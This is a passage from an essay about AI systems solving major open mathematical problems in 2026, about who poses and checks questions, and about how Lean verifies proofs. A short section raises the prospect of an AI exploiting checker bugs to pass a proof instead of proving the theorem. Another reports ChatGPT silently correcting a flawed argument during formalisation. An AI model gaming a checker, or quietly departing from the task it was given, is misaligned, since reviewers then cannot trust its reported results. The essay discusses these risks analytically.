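3. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of these, which concerned the Euler equations, a version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity.
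4. They then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the best insights from each group, and gave these to the others.
6. They switched the agents to a further-trained model when it became available.

A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof of C and D after 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups," the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The agents produced the ideas, and people decided which groups should receive them, which is closer to managing a research group than to proving theorems. The staff also split the four statements among groups so that nobody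 had to guess whether the equations break down, using computing power in place of one of Gowers's hints.

Some of the mathematics came from outside OpenAI. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out that the outside force, which most experts leave out of the problem, might offer a way to break the equations. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this approach about a year earlier and worked on it with Alpöge, using language models. By mid-August they had broken the Euler equations with a smooth force. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said his company's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, but its Euler proof did not. Who deserves the credit is in dispute.

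OpenAI's staff gave the agents every version of the problem, so the agents also chose which one to answer. They solved a version with a force. Liu says mathematicians expected this version to be much easier than the one without a force, and find it less interesting. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with a lot of help from AI, posted a proof that the equations can break down without a force too. Liu notes that nobody had yet checked the proof independently and that the pair had not released its numerical part.

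### One prompt for each problem

In May Litt observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics came from working through whole lists of problems, while a person picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. In October OpenAI used the list approach on a much larger scale. It ran an internal model on about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model produced 722 manuscripts with 372 groups of results, and Liu notes that the manuscripts list no human authors.

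People at OpenAI posed these questions only in the sense of putting them on a list. About half the manuscripts were unverified when the company released them, and it withdrew three the next day. Calling these people question-posers and checkers therefore overstates what they did before the release. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, writes that few people, if any, fully understand even the results that came with Lean proofs.

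The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one must choose true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm, the hardest step, on 16 October with no human input. That leaves open how much people did on the rest. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release.

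### Guidance from number theorists

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, writing, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). A person has a larger role in this wording than in Anthropic's account of the 3-SAT algorithm. Alpöge describes guiding the approach through repeated attempts, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

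Alpöge began the project as something like a senior collaborator and ended it trying to keep up. Lean checked all 17 million lines of the proof, and Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would be more than 250,000 pages long. Pagel points out that nobody has read the 17 million lines, and that they probably contain unknown links between branches of mathematics.

In December Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. A class group measures how badly unique factorization fails in a number system. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 breaks into primes only as 2 × 3. If one allows numbers of the form a + b√−5, with integers a and b, then 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and neither product can be factored further. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*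 (2026), a team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

### The cases side by side

| Result | Where the problem came from | Key idea | Steering | Found the proof | Explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | Erdős, 1946; OpenAI included it in a test | The model, using known number theory | None | The model | Nine mathematicians |
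| Jacobian conjecture, July | Keller, 1939; Mathew suggested it | Claude Fable, by Alpöge's account | Alpöge, to an unknown extent | Claude Fable | Tao and others |
| Zeta zeros, August | Sumner asked for something harder | Claude, combining published results | Encouragement from Sumner | Claude | Claude, then Alpöge and Furman |
| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | The agents, with a method close to earlier human work | Repeated, by OpenAI's staff | About 10,000 agents | OpenAI's write-up |
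| OpenAI's 4,000 problems, October | A list of open problems | The model | Mostly none after one prompt | The model | Hardly anyone so far |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October (Anthropic's proof) | A standing conjecture | Claude | None for the core algorithm | Claude | Researchers with simpler proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge and Claude | Alpöge, until Claude outpaced him | Alpöge and Claude | Nobody yet in full |
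| Cohen–Lenstra case, December | Predictions from the 1980s | The agents, with Pagano's guidance | Pagano | Gemini 4 agents | Google DeepMind's paper |

Almost every question in the table was posed before the AI that answered it existed. In 2026, people mainly chose problems that earlier mathematicians had posed, and in October they chose thousands of them. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether people will keep inventing good questions.

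Steering did not decline steadily over the year. The unit distance proof needed none in May, but Pagano was still guiding agents in December. The problems differ so much in difficulty that these dates alone say little about a trend. The Euler equations offer a better comparison. Buckmaster and Alpöge needed about a year of work with language models, while OpenAI's newer model needed about 50 hours. The comparison is rough, because Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the version with a force and OpenAI proved the version without one, but it suggests that people are spending less time on problems of similar difficulty. They then take on harder problems, where they start steering again.

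People steered in different ways. Sumner needed no mathematics, and OpenAI's staff mainly needed to judge which problems and partial results looked promising. Alpöge and Pagano are specialists in their problem's field. Steering will be a job for managers if all it still requires is encouragement and allocating computing power. But if hard problems continue to need people like Alpöge and Pagano, people will still do some of the mathematics, and the strong form of the two-role claim will be wrong about those problems.

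The work in the table's last column is also hard to classify as posing or checking. For at least four of the eight results, mathematicians rewrote, simplified or explained a proof that others already had good reason to think was correct. Bloom argues that the nine authors "significantly improved" a valid proof and that people still play a vital part in digesting such results.

### What the accounts leave out

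All eight results are successes, and most of what is public about them comes from the companies whose models produced them. Wood points out that the unit distance proof doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The October run is unusual in having a published total of problems tried. If each of the 372 groups of results corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. Its successes on the other lists are harder to judge because, for example, OpenAI doesn't give the size of the Erdős collection. OpenAI did rerun its models on the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing to see how often they succeeded.

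Information about computing costs is also patchy. OpenAI reports that its agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, over 4,000 times as many as Claude produced for the zeta result, but it gives no price. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate by Mowshowitz that a customer would have paid about $22 million at retail prices. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a guess that the work cost OpenAI about $1 million. The agents used about 170 billion more tokens on the rest of the problems, and OpenAI announced no solution to any other Millennium problem.

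Even the amount of steering can be disputed. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI finished the Navier–Stokes proof with a single prompt, while the company describes a week of decisions by its staff. Companies have a motive to make their models look independent, but they may also have one to stress the human part, especially when mathematicians are angry with them. Claims of "no human input" also cover only what happens after somebody starts the model, which leaves out the researchers who designed its training and the mathematicians whose papers it learned from. Victor Wang, a co-author of the companion paper, asks whether Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna imagined, when they wrote their papers, that an AI might use them to derive headline results.

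Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, used software that scores texts by their wording to compare AI accounts of 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The AI accounts put more emphasis on having resolved the problem, by about one standard deviation (a measure of how much the human papers differ from one another). The human papers scored higher on explaining methods (by 1.2 standard deviations), stating limits (0.7) and raising further questions (1.1). The sample is small, and Ding had the complete AI texts for only five problems, but the differences held when Ding left out any one problem.

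Jiang, Liang and colleagues, including Tao, propose in their 2026 survey *From Solvers to Research* that reports of AI mathematics should record the exact target, the model and its tools, the resources used, every human intervention and the history of review. Anthropic's account of the zeta result comes closest to this standard, with the number of failed ideas, the number of tokens, Sumner's part and detailed transcripts. Three months later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note.

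## Choosing and posing questions

It is still unclear who will ask the questions that come after the old problems AI settled in 2026. Forecasts often say that people will supply "the ideas", which can mean choosing problems or thinking of ways to solve them, and each of these covers two different jobs.

### Four kinds of idea

All four jobs appear in the history of the unit distance problem:

- *Choosing priorities* means deciding which subjects deserve a field's time. Somebody had to think that distances between points were worth studying at all.
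- *Framing* turns that interest into a question with a definite answer. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points can lie exactly one unit apart.
- *Forming a conjecture* (in the sciences, a hypothesis) means guessing the answer. Erdős guessed that no arrangement does much better than a carefully scaled grid.
- *Finding a line of attack* means thinking of a way to settle the matter. OpenAI's model built its arrangements from more and more complicated number systems.

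Posing questions covers choosing priorities and framing. A conjecture falls between posing and answering, since it is both a question for everyone else and a first attempt at the answer. In this case, OpenAI's model found the approach and worked from a conjecture opposite to Erdős's.

Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that AI makes generating ideas nearly effortless, but he was talking about hypotheses. In the passage that The Decoder quotes, he speaks of generating thousands of theories for "a given scientific problem", which somebody has already chosen and framed. His remark leaves open whether good questions have also become easy to produce.

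### Lines of attack and hypotheses

Machines are strongest at finding ways to approach a problem, and some could do this long before language models. Quanta Magazine describes how Mario Krenn and other doctoral students at the University of Vienna spent months in 2014 looking for a way to observe a particular quantum state. Krenn wrote a program called Melvin, left it running overnight and had a design for the experiment by morning. The design was lopsided, although the state they wanted was symmetrical, and Krenn's adviser, Anton Zeilinger, thought bias had kept the group from seeing it. The experiment worked four years later. Robert Fickler, who worked on it, felt that the group could have found the design without the program, but acknowledged that they hadn't.

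Machines have also long worked with hypotheses. King describes Adam, a robot that King's group built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam stored background biology and competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way, though its designers had chosen the subject in advance.

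Google's AI co-scientist takes questions from its users, and its agents propose, debate and rank answers. The microbiologists Penadés and Costa, who tried it in 2025, asked how a type of virus spreads its genetic material. The system arrived at their own unpublished answer, which is good evidence that it can find a true hypothesis, but this was only one question. Costa thought the pair's own thinking had got stuck. They compared the system to a very powerful search engine, and Penadés did not know whether a machine could ask a very good question, which he called "the most valuable thing".

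Google's own report on the system describes laboratory tests of hypotheses that nobody had confirmed before. Some of the existing drugs that the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells in a dish, and some of its suggested targets for treating liver scarring showed promise in lab-grown liver tissue. Specialists chose which suggestions to test, so these results don't show how often the system's suggestions work overall.

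In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked specialists in language processing to rate research proposals without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The raters found the machine's proposals more novel and slightly less feasible. In a follow-up the next year, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a proposal assigned to them at random. Reviewers who saw the finished projects ranked the human ideas above the machine's. This suggests that people overrate machine proposals when they judge them before anyone has tried them. The machine proposals came from a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence of how today's models would do.

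For a later survey, Krenn trained an AI system on millions of papers, had it write personalised research ideas and asked colleagues across the Max Planck Society to score them from 1 to 5. More than 100 took part. Most ideas got a 1, but about a quarter got a 4 or a 5, meaning "interesting" or "very interesting". At that rate, a scientist can find an interesting idea in minutes by reading about four. The survey did not test whether the interesting ideas led anywhere, which takes far longer to find out. It also left out the views of scientists like Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist at Leipzig University, who declined to take part because she did not see how producing more ideas faster would solve any of science's problems.

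### Framing and priorities

Anybody can produce a new framing in a few seconds. Sean Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, shows this by inventing the "Goedecke set", which contains every natural number whose digits add up to a prime. It includes 12, because 1 + 2 = 3, but not 13. The definition is precise but gives nobody a reason to care about the set. Goedecke argues that people need years or decades of hard work to tell which concepts are worth having.

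King lists how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify as an unresolved challenge. The mathematics of 2026 has done little to change this. Claude's fallback in August, a better bound on the zeta function's zeros, was a target that mathematicians had pursued for years, and OpenAI's agents took their version of the Navier–Stokes problem from the Clay Mathematics Institute's list. In both cases the machines chose among questions that people had already posed.

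Machines already produce something like a list of priorities. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared problems two at a time, and a statistical model combined their judgments into a ranking. The criteria included how famous a problem is, how central it is to its field, and how much would follow from solving it. Language models learn which problems are famous from what mathematicians write, so the ranking partly reflects mathematicians' own priorities. Ranking known problems also can't identify ones that nobody has noticed.

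### Braverman's argument from authority

Some reasons to expect people to keep posing questions assume that machines will remain unable to do certain things, which looks risky after a year like 2026. King's view that people are better at spotting important questions assumes that machines won't catch up. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) claims that nobody can work out what to ask without understanding the subject, but this favors people only if machines don't come to understand it too.

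Mark Braverman (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton University, makes a better argument in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, one that would hold even if machines overtook people at posing questions. He points out that all true theorems are equally true and that most have no direct practical use, so logic can't determine which of them matter. Theorems matter because people value them. A machine can help people explore and evaluate, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*", because people are the reference point. A more capable machine still couldn't decide this, just as a more knowledgeable doctor still couldn't decide whether a patient wants the treatment.

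Until recently, mathematicians could avoid arguing about which problems were worth solving because they judged results mostly by difficulty. Now that machines solve hard problems on demand, Braverman thinks mathematicians will have to argue about this openly, and that outsiders are wrong to call it moving the goalposts. If alchemy made gold easy to produce, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering their estimates of its value.

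The argument is convincing about goals, but it covers less of question-posing than it first appears to. Suppose a field has decided that it wants a treatment for liver scarring. Which of two questions is more likely to lead to one is a matter of fact, and a machine might judge it better than any biologist. Similarly, in pure mathematics, someone who values a problem because working on it will produce new methods is making a prediction that could be wrong. People have authority over what they want, but that gives them no special skill at finding the questions that will get it, and finding those questions is most of the work.

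### An oracle that proposes questions

Suppose an oracle could truthfully answer any well-posed question, instantly and for free. This is less far-fetched than it used to be. Daniel Litt writes in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that three years ago AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, and that they now resolve major open questions autonomously. With such an oracle, people would no longer need to find or check proofs, but they would still need to ask the questions. They would also have to make some questions well-posed first, because "What should topologists work on?" has no definite answer until somebody says by what standard.

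Suppose that the oracle also proposes questions, and that they are better than ours. Here, "better" means that whenever a field pursues both, its members agree ten years later that they are more glad to have answers to the oracle's questions than to their own. Braverman's point still holds, because the oracle's questions are better only by a standard that people set, and if people had wanted something else, other questions would have been better.

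But the standard itself can now be predicted. A topologist can ask the oracle, "Which open question would we be most pleased, in 2036, to have had answered?" That is a well-posed question about people, and the oracle can answer it. A department that wants good questions then has a strong reason to take the oracle's list. The topologists would keep the authority to refuse it but would rarely use it, just as patients rarely refuse treatment from a doctor whose advice has always served them well.

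Their taste might also drift. Students who grew up on the oracle's questions would learn from them what a good question looks like. If the oracle had proposed quite different questions, the students might have been just as pleased with those by 2036. The oracle would have partly created the standard that made its proposals "better."

So people could defer to machines about research questions without ever deciding that machines should choose them. Braverman fears something close to this, warning in an essay that many mathematicians already talk as if human irrelevance were settled, that such resignation is contagious, and that nobody can govern a world in which everyone defers blindly to machines. Bastos told Quanta Magazine that work using AI gets grants and journal publications more easily, and that colleagues had begun relying on AI literature reviews without checking the citations. Deference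 would probably begin with small conveniences like these rather than with decisions about what science is for.

Deference is not inevitable, because people who want to pursue their own questions may turn down better ones. Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, jokes that the way to get graduate students to work on an idea is to let them think it was theirs. Academics have more freedom than employees to pursue their own questions.

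Braverman adds that a community is a credible judge of what matters only while plenty of its members are "actively doing the work". By this reasoning, people who only posed questions and checked answers would lose some of their standing to pose questions, which is a problem for the strong form of the two-role claim.

### Are good problems running out?

Even if people keep the job of posing questions, it may become harder. On 8 September 2026 Tao (2026) warned that AI is using up good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Anyone can make up a new problem, but Tao compares the situation to that of a country short of drinking water though surrounded by ocean. Working out the 10^10^10th digit of pi is an open problem, but solving it would teach nobody anything. A good problem connects to other questions and is neither too easy nor hopeless with existing methods. The 57,410 open problems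 that the website Left to Solve lists for AI agents to attack therefore don't remove the worry, and neither does the infinity of possible problems, which Tao himself stresses in the slides *Math 2.0* (2026).

In a post on 3 September, when the million-dollar Navier–Stokes problem was still open, Tao used it as an example of a question whose value lies in what mathematicians learn by working on it. Engineers already simulate fluids well enough to forecast the weather, and Tao thought a proof either way would do little to change that. An answer that came mostly from AI could settle the question but spoil it as a source of further progress. A week later, Tao listed what is lost when a machine goes straight to the goal, including "new targets located", the questions people come across on the way to an answer.

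A small model makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a field has 100 good open problems. People solve 5 a year, and each solution turns up one new good problem, so the stock stays at 100. Machines then solve 20 a year, but nobody lingers over the solutions and only one in four turns up a new problem. The field now loses 20 problems a year and gains 5, and it runs out in less than seven years. In general the stock changes each year by

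b − (1 − r)s

where s is the number of problems solved, r is the number of new good problems that each solution turns up, and b is the number that arrive from elsewhere. If r is 1 or more, faster solving does no harm. If r is below 1, faster solving drains the stock unless b makes up the difference.

Nobody in this argument gives a figure for r. The mathematicians who signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Goedecke quotes, fear that r is falling. The declaration says that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground". Almost 5,000 people had signed it by mid-September, including 25 Fields medalists. But r may depend on what people do after a problem is solved. The unit distance proof soon led Sawin to a better bound, and anyone can now ask what the best possible bound is. If people have the time to study machine proofs closely enough, r could recover.

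Others hope to raise b. *AIM* (Matthew Colbrook, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, announces a public collection of open problems in applied mathematics, each with a precise statement, the reasons for caring about it and references. Colbrook hopes that students and early-career researchers in particular will use it to practise asking good questions. *Open problems, open mathematics* (Antonio Auffinger, 2026) points to biology, where attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift over time once helped to motivate a new class of random processes, and where researchers now collect complex data that call for new mathematics.

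András Juhász, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, rejects part of the premise. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that people should preserve their ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not preserve unsolved problems "merely to protect a familiar way of working". This is a persuasive reply to nostalgia, but it doesn't resolve Tao's worry, because Tao expects the ability to explore to suffer when the good problems are gone.

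Machines also make it harder to find new problems of the right difficulty. A supervisor choosing a problem for a student needs to know roughly how hard it is. In a later post in the same thread, Tao writes that AI has flattened the difficulty of problems in many areas, with no clear line between those that machines can solve and those that they can't. He blames this partly on AI companies not disclosing their failures. A strong model's failed attempt would be useful to know about, since it marks a problem as hard. Left to Solve does publish its failures, in a "graveyard" that records each attempt its users have handed back and the reason.

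### Rumours and secrecy

If AI makes answers easy to get, a good question becomes the valuable part of research, and sharing it becomes risky. Tao observes that a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run began with a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. Researchers who expect this may stop sharing promising directions, which Tao thinks would reverse centuries of open science.

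Auffinger, a mathematician at Northwestern University, reports that some colleagues already say they will stop posting papers online before publication. Trainees have rushed papers out for fear that others would quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work, and Auffinger now advises students to be extra careful with work in progress. Auffinger suspects that mathematicians could be open because turning even a complete outline into a proof took so much effort. If a machine can do that in a day, others have more reason to steal the outline.

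Secrecy also reduces the supply of questions. People who hear a half-formed idea can point out obstacles, see paths its owner missed or take the problem in a new direction. In the model, less sharing lowers r.

In *Only Anatevka*, Ethan Sussman (2026) doubts that AI companies deserve all the blame when mathematicians abandon projects because a language model has proved the same result. A petition had complained that mathematicians may be "forced to abruptly abort" such projects, and Sussman asks, "Forced by whom?" Mathematicians could still finish a different proof. They drop these projects because their profession rewards whoever gets there first, and according to Sussman, they could change that. Auffinger gives a precedent from biology, where researchers on the Human Genome Project agreed to release DNA sequences rapidly.

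### Narrower topics in the natural sciences

Mathematicians have mostly described these pressures from experience, but researchers have measured a related effect in the natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in Nature, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to read titles and abstracts and identify papers that had used AI methods. It found 310,957 such papers, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts (an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect).

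In a study by Hao and colleagues, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. AI may not be the cause, because scientists who take up new tools may be more ambitious or better funded. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people in similar early-career positions, but they say they can't fully establish the cause.

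The researchers measured the range of topics using a model that places each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar topics close together. They drew batches of AI papers and batches of other papers and measured how wide a region each batch covered. The median AI batch covered 4.63% less. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

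The narrowing occurred even though a typical AI paper and the papers that cite it cover slightly more ground than their non-AI counterparts. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues use the term "lonely crowds" for researchers who gather around a few popular works but build less on one another's work. A topic's popularity and funding explained almost none of the pattern. Data availability explained much more, since researchers applied AI methods where data were plentiful.

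People chose the questions in nearly all of these papers, but their tools affected which ones they chose. A scientist whose method needs a million measurements looks for a question with that much data. Hao and colleagues expect the origins of natural phenomena, for example, to get less attention because data about them are scarce.

The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole has not narrowed by that much. Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science, where most work on AI methods appears, and their model misses uses of AI that a title and abstract don't mention. Most of their evidence predates language models that can propose a hypothesis from published papers alone. The results since 2023 show the same trend, but Hao and colleagues treat them as preliminary.

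## Checking a mathematical proof

Somebody has to check an AI system's answer, whoever posed the question. If the system has written its proof in ordinary prose, experts have to read it, and they often find that it is wrong, is already known or answers a different question.

### How often machine proofs fail

In January 2026 Feng, Trinh and colleagues published *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a study of 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. They gave the problems to an AI agent built on Google's Gemini model, and an AI checker threw out most of the answers. That left 212, of which 12 were too ambiguous to grade. Mathematicians judged the other 200:

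- 137 were wrong.
- 50 were correct but didn't answer the question Erdős had in mind, often because a loosely worded problem had a trivial solution.
- 8 answered the intended question, but the solution was already in the literature.
- 5 answered it and seemed to be new.

The AI checker had therefore let through about two wrong answers for every correct one. A formal proof would have exposed the 137 errors. It would have exposed the 50 misreadings only if somebody had first stated the intended question correctly, and it would not have shown that the 8 old results were already known.

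Models have improved a great deal since then. Tao reports on the second round of First Proof, in which four systems, using models available in late May, tried ten unpublished research problems and expert referees graded the answers. For seven of the problems, the referees considered at least one system's answer essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. To match that score, a mathematician would have to ask all four systems and recognise the good answers.

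About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. They make up less than 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without it, but that counts only the errors somebody has noticed, and few people have read the papers closely.

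Qualified readers can be hard to find. Tao writes that sites such as the Erdős problems database hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many probably correct, and that in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof. Some of the people who submitted proofs said they weren't qualified to judge them.

### What Lean checks

About a hundred years ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If the list contains "P" and "if P then Q", the next line may be "Q". Mathematicians accept this definition but don't write that way. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of nobody who has submitted an article that follows it strictly, because the list would be far too long.

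Lean fills in the missing lines with small programs called tactics, such as `simp` and `ring` in the first section's proof about odd numbers, which search for the detailed steps. Lean passes the steps they find to its kernel, the small part of the system that checks whether a proof is valid. Whenever a proof uses "if P then Q" to reach Q, the kernel checks that it also contains a proof of exactly P. If P is "n is greater than 1" and the proof has established only that n is greater than 0, the kernel rejects it. The kernel applies the same checks whether a tactic, a person or a language model wrote the steps.

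Lean proofs start from axioms, and three are standard. One lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty collection. The others concern when two statements count as equal and how to treat related objects as a single object. Users can add their own axioms, including the statement they want to prove. They can also leave a gap by writing `sorry`, which makes Lean accept the missing piece for the time being. A reader can detect added axioms and gaps in seconds by asking Lean to list the axioms that a theorem depends on.

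Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for everyday use. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to formally verify their own papers.

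### Errors in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language.

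The proof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. A nonsensical expression there could produce a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that happened to let the expression through. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a report of the problem.

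Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on a blog about proof assistants, used the episode to question the value of independent checkers. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura, who created Lean, reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

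Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, already contains one. The official kernel checked the proof of this, so users still rely on that kernel to some extent. Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, in case the software that runs the original has a bug. The shared blind spots that worry the economists are much less likely with several checkers of different designs, which would have to make compatible mistakes about the same proof.

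An AI system might look for bugs in Lean on its own, because cheating is easier than proving the theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs like deliberately misleading code. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

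Lean can't tell whether a formal statement is what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. This short piece of Lean appears to refute it:

```
theorem fermat_is_false :
    ¬ (∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n) :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
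```

The symbol ¬ means "it is not true that", and ∀ means "for all". The last line sets x, y and z to 0 and n to 3, and the two uses of `norm_num` confirm that 3 ≤ 3 and that 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The proof is valid, but ℕ, Lean's whole numbers, includes 0, and whoever wrote the statement forgot to require that x, y and z be positive. Buzzard uses the same slip as an example.

This mistake is easy to notice because its result is absurd. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous, since Lean accepts the proof, as the author expected. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from FormalSLT, a Lean project on the theory of statistical learning. The theorem concerned a series of random quantities, which we can think of as the winnings from a series of bets. It required the average winnings from each bet, given everything that had happened before, to be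 zero. By mistake, the formal version also required each bet's winnings to be known in advance. If we already know what a bet will pay, its average payout is that amount, so every bet had to pay zero. Lean accepted the proof, but the theorem covered only bets on which nobody ever wins or loses anything.

Buzzard counts about 290 OpenAI theorems from October that come with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem was checked.

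The amount of reading needed depends on what Lean's library already contains. Mathlib, the main library, has over 100,000 definitions, which experts check carefully. A statement that uses only these may take a few lines. But the company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, and the meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. Buzzard has not met anybody who claims to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups, and thinks that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Lean accepts the proof. This is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition would probably have made some step fail, but it is weaker than having somebody read the definitions.

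For this reason, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are alarmed by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they say they think such haste could do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a library would affect every later theorem that uses it.

Even a correct formal statement with a valid proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT silently corrected the factorisation, so Lean accepted the proof while the written argument remained wrong.

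Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function to control another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and proves its bound differently. They don't claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But mathematicians who want to reuse that lemma will need to check it themselves.

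### The Riemann hypothesis

Nobody could have refereed Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean by reading them. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November, after checking the four things that Buzzard had said, nine days earlier, people should ask about any such proof:

1. *Is the formal statement right?* The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
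2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people ran all of it through Lean without errors.
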